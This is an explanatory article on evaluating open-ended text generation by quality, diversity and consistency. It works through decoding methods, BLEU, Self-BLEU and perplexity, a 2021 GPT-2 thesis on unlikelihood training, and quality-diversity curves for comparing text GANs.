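# Evaluating open-ended text generation by quality, diversity and consistency

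## What open-ended generation is and what the three properties mean

In open-ended text generation, a computer writes text for a prompt that has many acceptable answers, such as the first line of a story, a remark in a chat or a request for ideas. In directed generation, the input largely determines the output. For example, a translation has to keep the meaning of the source sentence, and a summary has to stick to its document. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made this distinction in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* and placed some tasks, such as goal-oriented dialogue, in between. Much everyday chatbot use is open-ended. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, filtered a log of real conversations down to short English queries and counted 26,070 open-ended ones and 8,817 that called for a single answer.

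Evaluators look at three properties of open-ended text. Quality is how good a single text is, diversity is how much several texts differ from one another, and consistency is the absence of contradictions. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, a master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, Nguyen (2021) argued that an evaluation has to cover all three. More recently, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports role-playing quality, role consistency over several turns and response diversity.

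### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the text so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A separate rule, the decoding method, picks one token. The program adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a set length. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, distinguishes decoding from training and from the wording of the prompt. The same model can write very different texts from the same prompt if the decoding method changes.

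The table shows an invented example. The text so far is "She takes the", the sentence will end "to school", and for simplicity the vocabulary has only five tokens. Each column after the second shows how likely one decoding method is to pick each token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 0.50 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
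| train | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| bike | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.15 |
| yacht | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.08 |
| spoon | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. The other methods sample at random from altered probabilities. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which raises "bus" from 0.50 to 0.73. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which makes "yacht" more likely but also more than triples the probability of "spoon". Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales them, so with k = 2 the probability of "bus" becomes 0.50 divided by 0.75, or about 0.67. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps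 the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. "Bus", "train" and "bike" add up to 0.90, so a p just above 0.90 also keeps "yacht" but excludes "spoon".

The advantage of top-p over top-k is that the number of candidate tokens varies with the context. After "Once upon a", a model might give "time" a probability of 0.97. Top-k with k = 2 would keep a second candidate, while top-p at 0.95 would keep only "time". After "Her favourite animal was the", dozens of tokens are reasonable, and a small k excludes most of them.

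Beam search, an older method, keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, an opening about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full, unaltered probabilities produced gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues traced the repetition to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. The gibberish came from the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up too often. Top-k and top-p truncation remove this tail. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers have since largely abandoned beam search for chat and creative writing, usually set p between 0.9 and 0.95, and almost always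 combine temperature with truncation.

### Perplexity, n-grams, BLEU and embeddings

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). For a single token, this is one divided by the token's probability, so in the table it is 2 for "bus" and 12.5 for "yacht". A storyteller might well prefer "yacht", so Nguyen warns against reading high perplexity as low quality. Holtzman and colleagues likewise held that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible.

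An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens: "takes the bus" contains the 2-grams "takes the" and "the bus".

BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation, measures how many n-grams (sequences of n words) a text shares with one or more reference texts. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, counting no n-gram more often than a reference contains it. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the candidate is shorter than its reference. For example, the candidate "she takes the yacht to school" shares five of its six words with the reference "she takes the bus to school", along with three of its five 2-grams, one of its four 3-grams and none of its three 4-grams. Because one share is zero, the geometric mean is zero, and so is the BLEU score unless the evaluator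 applies a smoothing correction.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" share only the word "a", but a good embedding model puts them near each other. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction.

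### Why one reference answer is not enough

The yacht sentence scored zero even though it wasn't wrong. In translation, a reference represents the narrow range of right answers fairly well, but an open-ended prompt has a much wider range of good answers. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to the emergency services. The reference reply asks when the break-in happened. Asking whether anything was stolen, or promising to send someone, would be just as good, but neither reply shares much wording with the reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that BLEU with a single reference is often close to zero even for very good open-ended text.

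Collecting more references helps, but automatic metrics can still agree only weakly with human ratings. Gupta and colleagues paid crowd workers to write four further replies for each of 6,740 dialogue contexts. For 100 of the contexts, workers also rated the appropriateness of five replies, one from each of four dialogue systems and one from a person. Each automatic metric scored a reply against the reference it matched best. The rank correlation between BLEU on 2-grams and the human ratings rose from 0.03 with one reference to 0.21 with five. The correlation rose for all eleven metrics, but the highest was still only 0.28.

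Larger sets of references do not remove the difficulty. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave five small open models 11,528 questions from a Reddit discussion forum and compared their answers with the human replies, a median of 14 per question. The models' single-word BLEU scores lay between 21.1% and 22.6%. When the researchers matched replies with an answer to a different question, the average was still 16.6%, so about three quarters of the score came from words that any two English texts tend to share. Embedding similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones far better, but gave the five models almost identical scores. Part of the reason may be that the models really are similar, since three larger models acting as judges could barely tell them apart either.

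### Quality, diversity and consistency

Quality is how good a single text is on its own, meaning whether it is fluent, makes sense and fits the prompt. Across-sample diversity is how much several texts differ from one another when they answer the same prompt or a set of prompts. Within-text consistency is whether a text avoids contradicting its own earlier statements, its prompt or the character the prompt assigns. The three invented sets below continue the line "Mara found a brass key under the kitchen floor", and each fails on only one property.

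Poor quality:

- "Key was thing of much shine. Mara did go it to cellar and was open very."
- "She sell key at market for three coin and buying was a goat of her."
- "Out of Mara hand it fell to river, so fish have it now for always."

No diversity:

- "It fitted the cellar door, and behind the door stood her grandmother's piano."
- "She tried the cellar door. It opened, and out of the dark loomed her grandmother's piano."
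- "The key opened the cellar, where her grandmother's piano waited under a sheet."

No consistency:

- "She had never married. That evening she showed the key to her husband, who was peeling potatoes."
- "She threw it into the harbour and watched it sink. An hour later she took it from her pocket and unlocked the boathouse."
- "It was solid silver, and the jeweller paid her enough for a winter's coal."

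A reader can see what is wrong with the broken-English texts from just one of them. Each piano text is a perfectly good continuation, and the fault appears only when all three are read together. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) describes diversity in the strict sense as a property of a set, not of a single item. It also separates lexical diversity, which concerns wording, from semantic diversity, which concerns content. The piano texts have some lexical diversity and almost no semantic diversity.

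To measure diversity, an evaluator must therefore ask for several outputs. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) trains a model with a reward that compares each story with others in its group. Each story earns quality points for following the prompt, being complete and containing no commentary about the task. It earns fewer diversity points if its genre, style or tone is already common in the group, or if its characters' names appear in the other stories, so the same story can score high in one group and low in another. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) also scores quality and diversity separately, using groups of eight outputs. A model judge grades each output from 0 to 2 on readability, coherence, substance and freedom from breakdown, then sorts the usable ones into kinds. The diversity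 score is 0 if all eight are of one kind and 10 if all eight are of different kinds.

Consistency, like quality, can be judged from a single text, but finding a fault means comparing two places in it, or the text with its prompt, as with the silver key. The sentences between two conflicting passages may read well. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found such errors in long machine-written stories and sorted them into five categories: timeline and plot, characterisation, the rules of the story's world, factual detail, and narrative style. In one of their examples, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

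### Words with more than one meaning

Authors use these terms differently. "Coherence" often means that the parts of a text fit together, which makes it part of quality. Garcés Arias (2026), in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*, uses it for the average log probability of a text under an outside language model, a measure of predictability, and notes that logical consistency involves more than this. Nguyen treats consistency as commonsense reasoning, so factual mistakes count against it, as contradictions do. "Faithfulness" usually means that a summary agrees with its source document. In work on explanations, it means that a model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer. Krishnappa and colleagues use it for how well an answer reflects the views in a forum thread.

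"Diversity" can mean variety within one text or variety across a set of texts. The measure Garcés Arias calls diversity takes the share of distinct n-grams in one continuation for each length from two to four, then multiplies the shares together. It measures within-text repetition, meaning how often one text repeats its own words or phrases. Each of the three piano texts would get the top value of 1, since none repeats a pair of words, yet the three are nearly identical. Conversely, a model might loop on a different sentence each time, producing texts that differ from one another but are each tedious to read. Some metrics mix the two levels. Gupta and colleagues point out that Distinct, a common count of unique n-grams, pools the replies to all prompts, so it cannot show whether a system has more than one good answer to any of them.

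The difference between the levels matters because a fluent model that never loops can still give everyone the same answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries, with top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's responses to a query was above 0.8. Responses to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This contrast overstates the problem somewhat, since answers to one question share a topic, and the researchers offer the 0.1 to 0.2 range only as a guide to the scale. But when they asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 responses from the 25 models fell into two main clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

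Consistency also has two levels. Within-text consistency fails when a single text contradicts itself. In Nguyen's example, a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the store is open at the weekend and then that it is closed on Saturday. Across-sample consistency is the agreement in meaning between repeated answers to the same prompt. It fails if ten customers ask about Saturday in separate chats and six are told the shop is open while four are told it is closed, even though no single answer contradicts itself. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed the research since 2019 and found no commonly accepted definition of consistency. They report that evaluators test agreement either by sampling several answers to an identical prompt or by rewording the prompt.

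This kind of agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error when all 15 further random samples have the same meaning. Agreement is desirable for the shop's opening hours but less so for the three piano stories, which also agree with one another. Novikova and colleagues accept that lower consistency can help with brainstorming and other tasks that need originality.

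## A 2021 study that measured all three on GPT-2

In 2021 researchers had two ways to address the repetitive loops that greedy decoding produced. They could sample from the existing model with top-k or top-p, or change the training to make repetition less likely. Nguyen wanted to compare these methods on quality, diversity and consistency, but earlier studies had used different metrics for the same property. The thesis therefore covers both the choice of metrics and the comparison of models. Nguyen argued that sampling would be preferable if the methods performed equally well, because it needs no extra training.

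### Ordinary training and unlikelihood training

Nguyen fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 Small on the Harry Potter books. The model has about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nguyen split the books' 1.1 million words into passages of 200 tokens, with 6,220 for training and 778 each for development and testing. Nguyen trained one copy of the model for four epochs (passes through the training passages) with ordinary training, which raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Two other copies used unlikelihood training, one for a single epoch and one for four.

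Unlikelihood training comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. It keeps the ordinary objective and adds a penalty on tokens that the model should avoid, called negative candidates. The loss at each step is

−log p(x) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)),

where x is the correct next token, the sum runs over the negative candidates c, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the text so far is "the owl sat on the" and the next word in the book is "roof". The model gives "roof" a probability of 0.2 and "owl", which has already appeared, 0.4. With α at 1, the ordinary term is −log 0.2 = 1.61 and the penalty for "owl" is −log 0.6 = 0.51. If the model gave "owl" 0.75, the penalty would be 1.39.

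At the token level, the method's negative candidates are all the earlier tokens in the passage except the correct next one. At the sequence level, the model generates a continuation, and each token in a repeated n-gram becomes a negative candidate. Nguyen used each level for about half of the training updates. For the sequence-level updates, Nguyen gave the model 50 tokens, had it generate 100 more by greedy decoding, and penalized every repeated 4-gram.

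Welleck and colleagues cut the share of repeated 4-grams in GPT-2's text from 0.506 to 0.042 by fine-tuning it with the sequence-level penalty. They also had crowd workers compare continuations from a smaller model trained on Wikipedia articles. The workers preferred the version with both penalties to the ordinary one in 82% of pairs when both used beam search. When the ordinary model used top-p at 0.9, crowd workers preferred the version with penalties in 59% of pairs, which was not statistically significant, and language researchers preferred it in 83%. These raters saw one continuation from each model at a time, so they could not notice if a model wrote much the same thing for every prompt.

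### The candidate metrics

Nguyen prompted the three models with the first 50 tokens of every training passage and generated the next 150 using greedy decoding, top-p with values from 0.2 to 0.96, and top-k with values from 2 to 400. This made 57 combinations of model and setting with 6,220 continuations each, about 355,000 texts in all. The table lists the metrics Nguyen considered.

| Metric | Property | What it calculates | Better | Chosen |
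|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus-BLEU | Quality | Average BLEU of each generated text against all the human references | Higher | Yes |
| Forward perplexity | Quality | Perplexity of the generated texts under a model of human text | Lower | No |
| Acceptability | Quality | log P(s) / ((5 + length) / 6)^0.8 for a sentence s | Higher | No |
| Self-BLEU | Diversity | Average BLEU of each generated text against all the other generated texts | Lower | Yes |
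| Reverse perplexity | Diversity | Perplexity of human text under a model trained on the generated texts | Lower | No |
| seq-rep-n | Diversity | 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams) in each text, averaged over texts | Lower | No |
| Selection accuracy | Consistency | Share of sentence pairs in which the model finds the consistent sentence more probable | Higher | Yes |

An invented example shows how the two BLEU metrics work. A model writes "the owl sat on the roof", "the owl sat on the wall" and "a boat left at dawn". The human references are "the owl slept on the roof" and "the cat sat on the wall". To keep the arithmetic short, BLEU here uses only single words and 2-grams. All six words of the roof text occur in the references, and so do four of its five 2-grams, which gives a score of √(1 × 0.8) = 0.89. The wall text also scores 0.89. The boat text shares nothing with the references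 and scores 0. Corpus-BLEU for the set is the average of the three scores, 0.60.

Self-BLEU scores each generated text using the other generated texts as references. The roof text shares five of its six words and four of its five 2-grams with the wall text, so it scores √(0.83 × 0.8) = 0.82. The wall text also scores 0.82 and the boat text scores 0, for an average of 0.54. If the third text were "the owl sat on the gate", all three would score 0.82.

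The looping text "the owl sat on the owl sat on the owl sat on" has nine 4-grams, of which four are distinct, so its seq-rep-4 is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. Nguyen listed seq-rep-n under diversity, although it measures repetition within a text.

*Forward perplexity* measures how well a language model trained on human text predicts generated text. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 1/(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125). *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017) used the measure for fluency and noted that it cannot detect mode collapse, in which a generator produces only one or a few similar texts. A fluent sentence gets a low perplexity no matter how often the generator writes it.

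That paper's solution was *reverse perplexity*. The evaluator trains a fresh model on the generated texts and measures its perplexity on human text. If the generator never writes about boats, the fresh model will assign low probability to human sentences about boats. If the third token's probability in the calculation above drops from 0.125 to 0.001 because the word is missing from the generated texts, the perplexity rises from 4 to 20.

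The acceptability score estimates how natural a sentence seems to native speakers. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) took 50 English sentences from Wikipedia and made 200 flawed versions by machine-translating them into four other languages and back. Raters scored all 250 on a four-point scale. The study then tested several language models, including BERT, which predicts each word from the words on both sides of it. The best model came about as close to the average rating as a single human rater did.

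The divisor in the formula reduces the penalty that sentences get just for being long. For example, a sentence of seven tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log probability of −4.85 and a score of −4.85 / 2^0.8 = −2.79. A sentence of nineteen such tokens has a log probability 2.7 times as negative, but a score only 1.6 times as negative.

### Why Nguyen chose Corpus-BLEU and Self-BLEU

Across the 57 settings, forward perplexity and acceptability agreed closely. They also agreed with Corpus-BLEU, except at greedy decoding and very low p and k, where the two probability-based scores kept improving while Corpus-BLEU got worse. Nguyen compared this with the likelihood trap, a published finding that human ratings rise with a text's probability only up to a point. He concluded that Corpus-BLEU behaved most like human judgement and could detect mode collapse.

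This makes sense for loops, since BLEU caps credit for repeated n-grams, so the fifteenth copy of a sentence gets none. But it doesn't hold for every kind of collapse. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that a generator that keeps repeating one sentence from the human corpus scores 100%. The paper also objects that BLEU lowers the scores of grammatical sentences whose n-grams are new, as with the boat text above.

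No human rater checked the choice, and Nguyen listed such a check first among the tasks for future work. Papineni (2002) had reported that BLEU correlates highly with human judgements, but only for translations. The closest human check on similar models is in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020). Nadeem, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on news text and asked 602 crowd workers to rate how likely each generated sentence was to appear in a news article. Corpus-BLEU and the human ratings both showed top-k, top-p and temperature sampling performing about equally well at the same level of diversity. This is some support for Corpus-BLEU, though measures that agree on a tie may still disagree about which of two unequal systems is better.

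Nguyen's prompts are another weakness because they all came from passages the models had trained on, so a good continuation might be partly memorized from the book. Nadeem and colleagues took prompts from test data and references from separate validation data.

Among the diversity metrics, Self-BLEU and reverse perplexity generally agreed, while seq-rep-4 identified the most repetitive settings but barely separated the rest. Reverse perplexity requires training a new model for every setting, so Nguyen chose Self-BLEU for its simplicity. Self-BLEU also takes a lot of computation because it compares every text with every other, which means about 39 million comparisons per setting for 6,220 texts. Nguyen therefore calculated both BLEU metrics on 500 continuations per setting, which reduced Self-BLEU's comparisons to about 250,000.

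*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU three years before the thesis, as part of a software platform for comparing text generators. Many of these were generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network that tells real text from generated text. One of them, LeakGAN, had a higher BLEU on 4-grams against test data than an ordinary language model (0.355 against 0.305), but its Self-BLEU on 4-grams was also higher (0.848 against 0.583), so the gain in quality came with much less variety. *Texygen* already described its metrics as covering quality, diversity and consistency, although none of the five measures contradictions.

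The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work reporting that Self-BLEU can miss mode collapse. The score also depends on how many texts the evaluator compares, since a larger pool has more n-grams to match. Nguyen's Self-BLEU scores from 500 texts can therefore be compared with one another, but not with the scores Nadeem and colleagues obtained from 10,000.

### Less repetition, less diversity

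The thesis's most useful result is a case where repetition and diversity led to opposite conclusions. All figures below are for greedy decoding.

| Model | seq-rep-4 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, four epochs | 0.584 | 0.65 |
| Unlikelihood training, one epoch | 0.004 | 0.78 |
| Human text | 0.007 | not given |

The ordinary model looped badly. Given the opening words "Harry, who was shaking all over", it soon began repeating the sentence "I'm not going to tell you what happened" and continued until it reached the length limit. The unlikelihood model almost never repeated a 4-gram, even less often than the books did, but its texts resembled one another more than the ordinary model's did.

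Nguyen read the samples to find out why. One prompt had Harry spilling scrambled eggs, another had Ron and Hermione bickering, and a third began with someone shouting at a thief. All three continuations ended up at the Ministry of Magic, and two also involved getting back to Hogwarts. The unlikelihood loss doesn't discourage this, because the negative candidates for a text come only from that text. A model can mention the Ministry once in each of 6,220 stories without penalty.

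Welleck and colleagues had found that unlikelihood training made a model's vocabulary more varied, raising the number of distinct tokens across all greedy continuations from 10,800 to 15,400. The two findings are compatible, because a model can use more words and still tell the same story. Welleck's prompts also came from Wikipedia articles on many subjects, while Nguyen's came from a single series of novels. The Self-BLEU result comes from one training run and 500 texts, so the exact gap between 0.65 and 0.78 matters less than the kind of failure seen in the samples.

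Greedy decoding also limits what the comparison can say. It gives only one text per prompt, so Self-BLEU here compares answers to different prompts.

The ordinary model stopped looping when it used sampling, with no new training. Its seq-rep-4 fell from 0.584 with greedy decoding to 0.054 at p = 0.6 and 0.010 at p = 0.9, close to the human figure. Nguyen then plotted Corpus-BLEU against Self-BLEU for all the settings. The three models lay along similar lines, with no clear winner. More random decoding improved diversity and worsened quality in all three. GPT-2 Medium, about three times the size, did only slightly better. The tie favoured sampling, by the argument at the start of the thesis.

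Unlikelihood training was also hard to control. With four epochs of training, the model's continuation of the "shaking all over" prompt turned into gibberish after about a hundred tokens. With one epoch, the continuation was fluent but kept returning to the same door.

### Consistency as a choice between two sentences

Nguyen measured consistency with a method from Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. The evaluator gives a model some context and two possible next sentences, only one of which is consistent with the context. The sentence with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Selection accuracy is the share of pairs in which that choice is the consistent sentence, and guessing would score 0.5 on average.

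Suppose the context is "The shop is closed on Sundays". The consistent sentence, "Nobody can buy anything there at the weekend's end", has a perplexity of 30, and the contradiction, "The shop is open on Sundays", has a perplexity of 12. The model selects the contradiction because its perplexity is lower, and this counts as an error. If the model selects correctly in three other pairs, its selection accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75.

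Nguyen used two datasets. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences from sources such as speeches, letters and fiction, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Nguyen extracted 4,607 sentences that each came with one sentence that followed and one that contradicted. Nguyen also used 1,570 short everyday stories from StoryCloze, where the model reads four sentences and chooses between two endings.

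| Training | Small, MultiNLI | Small, StoryCloze | Medium, MultiNLI | Medium, StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond GPT-2's own | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary, four epochs | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Unlikelihood, one epoch | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Unlikelihood, four epochs | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning on the novels lowered MultiNLI accuracy, and unlikelihood training lowered it further. After four epochs, GPT-2 Small chose correctly in about 2,490 of the 4,607 cases, compared with about 2,300 expected from guessing. The standard error is about 0.007, so the drop in accuracy from 0.61 to 0.54 is not due to the choice of test sentences. On StoryCloze the standard error is about 0.012, which is too large to tell the small models apart.

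One possible explanation was that the Harry Potter books are too narrow a training text, so Nguyen repeated the experiment with 6,220 passages from Wikipedia. Unlikelihood training still gave lower scores on MultiNLI, 0.58 after one epoch and 0.59 after four, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Nguyen concluded that unlikelihood training might harm a model's logical reasoning.

Part of the drop in selection accuracy may also come from how the test works, with no change in what the model can infer. Selection accuracy depends on how probable each sentence is after the context, and the token-level penalty makes words from the context less probable. If the correct answers, which follow logically from the context, reuse more of its words than the contradictions do, the penalty lowers their probability more.

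Li, Roller and colleagues found that word overlap affects the measure, though in their data it favoured the contradictions. Their ordinary dialogue model gave a neutral sentence a lower perplexity than a contradicting one in only 18% of pairs, far below chance. They attributed this partly to how many words the contradictions shared with the context. For instance, after a speaker said that they did not like running, the model gave "I love running" a lower perplexity than "I despise running".

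They then applied unlikelihood training with different negative candidates, the tokens of sentences that people had labelled as contradictions, and the score rose from 18% to 78%. The thesis and this study therefore do not conflict over unlikelihood training in general, because it lowered the score when it penalized repeated words but raised it when it penalized contradictions.

The larger problem is that selection accuracy doesn't evaluate text the model has written. The evaluator supplies both sentences, and the model only assigns probabilities to them. Each model therefore gets a single score, which is the same whether it writes with greedy decoding or with k = 400. Nguyen measured quality and diversity for 57 settings but consistency for only the three models used in them, so the study can't show whether more random sampling leads to more contradictions.

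A model's StoryCloze score can fail to reflect the quality of the text it generates. The small model with four epochs of unlikelihood training lapsed into gibberish but scored 0.59, the same as the ordinary model.

### Extra training tasks

In a final experiment, Nguyen tried to make GPT-2 Small more consistent by training it on one of five extra tasks alongside next-word prediction. In two of them, the model worked with whole sentences and had to distinguish a real next sentence from a random one, or tell whether two sentences were in their original order or swapped. In the other three, it worked with single tokens and had to predict a word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to another word, or its TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare in others.

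The sentence-order task used the loss max(0, perplexity of the correct order − perplexity of the swapped order + margin). If the perplexity is 20 for the correct order and 24 for the swapped order, and the margin is 10, the loss is 6. The loss is zero only when the correct order's perplexity is lower by at least the margin.

Sentence-order training gave the best MultiNLI accuracy of the five extra tasks, 0.64 against 0.61 for ordinary fine-tuning. Next-sentence and TF-IDF training both gave 0.63, and the two grammatical tasks stayed at 0.61. GPT-2 Small had scored 0.65 before any fine-tuning, so three of the tasks recovered some of the accuracy lost by fine-tuning on novels, but none made the model more consistent than it had been. The sentence-order loss also trains the model to give the better of two sentence pairs a lower perplexity, which is very close to what selection accuracy tests,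 so part of the improvement may come from practice at this kind of comparison.

The models with sentence-order or next-sentence training did slightly worse on the quality-diversity plot. Nguyen suggests in one passage that consistency may trade off against quality and diversity, but says in the summary of the same experiment that the extra tasks did not harm either. The data are not strong enough to show which interpretation is right, because the difference is between lines fitted through scattered points, each model comes from a single training run, and the consistency gain is only 0.02 or 0.03. The TF-IDF model is also evidence against a general trade-off, since it matched the next-sentence model's accuracy and Nguyen did not list it among those that did worse.

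### What a repeat with current models would have to change

The main change would be to measure consistency in the generated texts themselves, separately for each decoding setting. This would require longer texts and a way to detect contradictions in stories, which later researchers have worked on. A 150-token continuation is about a hundred words, which leaves little room for contradictions such as a change in a character's eye colour. Measuring the generated texts would also avoid the need for the model's own sentence probabilities, which selection accuracy requires and commercial chat services often do not provide.

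Measuring diversity would require several continuations per prompt and a comparison across prompts. Self-BLEU alone would no longer be enough, because n-gram overlap misses the kind of similarity that Jiang and colleagues found in the metaphors about time. An embedding-based measure would detect more of it.

Any perplexity score would need a control for diversity. *Self-Regularized Flow Language Models* (2026) notes that lowering the temperature is enough to reduce the perplexity of generated text, so comparing models at one fixed temperature is misleading. The researchers drew 5,000 samples from each model at several temperatures, then estimated each model's perplexity at the point where the entropy of its word use, a measure of how varied the words are, equalled that of human web text.

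Choosing a quality metric would require human ratings of the same texts, including the looping and near-identical ones on which the metrics disagreed. The prompts and references should come from writing that is newer than the models' training data, since a model trained on the Harry Potter books can reproduce them. A repeat of the training comparison would also need several runs of each method, and would probably replace unlikelihood training with preference tuning. Preference tuning, now a standard step in building chat models, trains a model further towards answers that people or a reward model prefer.

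## Quality against diversity as a curve

The 2021 thesis compared its models by plotting quality against diversity at many decoding settings. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) had proposed this method to check researchers' claims about text GANs (generative adversarial networks such as LeakGAN). Papers on text GANs were reporting higher quality scores than ordinary language models achieved, and most measured only quality.

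### Why one quality score favoured text GANs

During ordinary training, a language model predicts each word from the real words before it. When it generates text, it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. Researchers called this mismatch exposure bias and suspected that it caused poor sentences.

A text GAN removes the mismatch. Its generator chooses each word based on the words it has already written, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates whether each sentence is human or generated. Training pushes the generator towards sentences that the discriminator mistakes for human ones. With images, training can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the discriminator's estimate. Words cannot change by tiny amounts, so SeqGAN, a text GAN from 2017, used reinforcement learning. It treated the discriminator's estimate as a reward and made sentences with high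 rewards more probable.

A generator can earn a high reward by repeating a few sentences that the discriminator accepts, and the two usual tests could not detect this. One was Corpus-BLEU. The other measured how improbable each generator's output was under an oracle, a small network with random parameters that defined an artificial language. Caccia and colleagues took the published scores on the oracle test and added those of an ordinary language model at three temperatures.

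| System | Improbability under the oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The ordinary model came last at temperature 1, but at 0.4 it beat every GAN without any new training. It got the best score of all at 0.001, where it writes the same sequence over and over.

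Caccia and colleagues therefore added a diversity measure, the probability that each generator assigns to held-out text, and compared the systems over a range of temperatures. The ordinary model outperformed SeqGAN and LeakGAN at every level of diversity. Cooperative training matched it but was much more complicated to run.

On real text they used a dataset of news sentences, with BLEU and Self-BLEU on n-grams of up to five words.

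| System | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Human training text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The ordinary model beat LeakGAN on both scores. SeqGAN had much worse quality than the ordinary model but somewhat better diversity, so this comparison alone doesn't show which is better. Over the whole temperature range, the ordinary model also beat SeqGAN. On a dataset of image captions, the ordinary model tied with LeakGAN on BLEU (0.21) and had a lower Self-BLEU (0.38 against 0.51). Forward and reverse perplexity gave the same ranking on the news data.

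Tuning effort does not explain the result, because the GANs received more of it. Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN from the best features of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations on each dataset, six times as many as for the ordinary model. The best of these GANs had the lowest learning rates and had trained for a long time as ordinary models before adversarial training began, so they remained close to an ordinary model.

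The choice of BLEU is a weaker point. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that the model's BLEU equalled that of human text, the sampled sentences made little sense. The samples became reliably good only at a temperature where five-word BLEU was twice the human value.

The 2018 result also covers only the GANs of its time. *InitialGAN* (2022) reports a text GAN that outperformed ordinarily trained models without any ordinary pretraining, although its slow training limits it to smaller datasets.

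### How to build and read a curve

To build a curve, an evaluator chooses the prompts, the number of texts and the two metrics, then generates one set of texts from each system at each of several temperatures. Caccia and colleagues call this a temperature sweep. Each set gives one point, with diversity on one axis and quality on the other, and the line through a system's points is its quality-diversity curve. In the invented example below, both scores run from 0 to 10 and higher is better.

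| Temperature | A: diversity | A: quality | B: diversity | B: quality | C: diversity | C: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 9.0 | 1 | 7.8 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 8.0 | 2 | 7.5 | 4 | 8.4 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6.5 | 4 | 7.0 | 6 | 5.5 |
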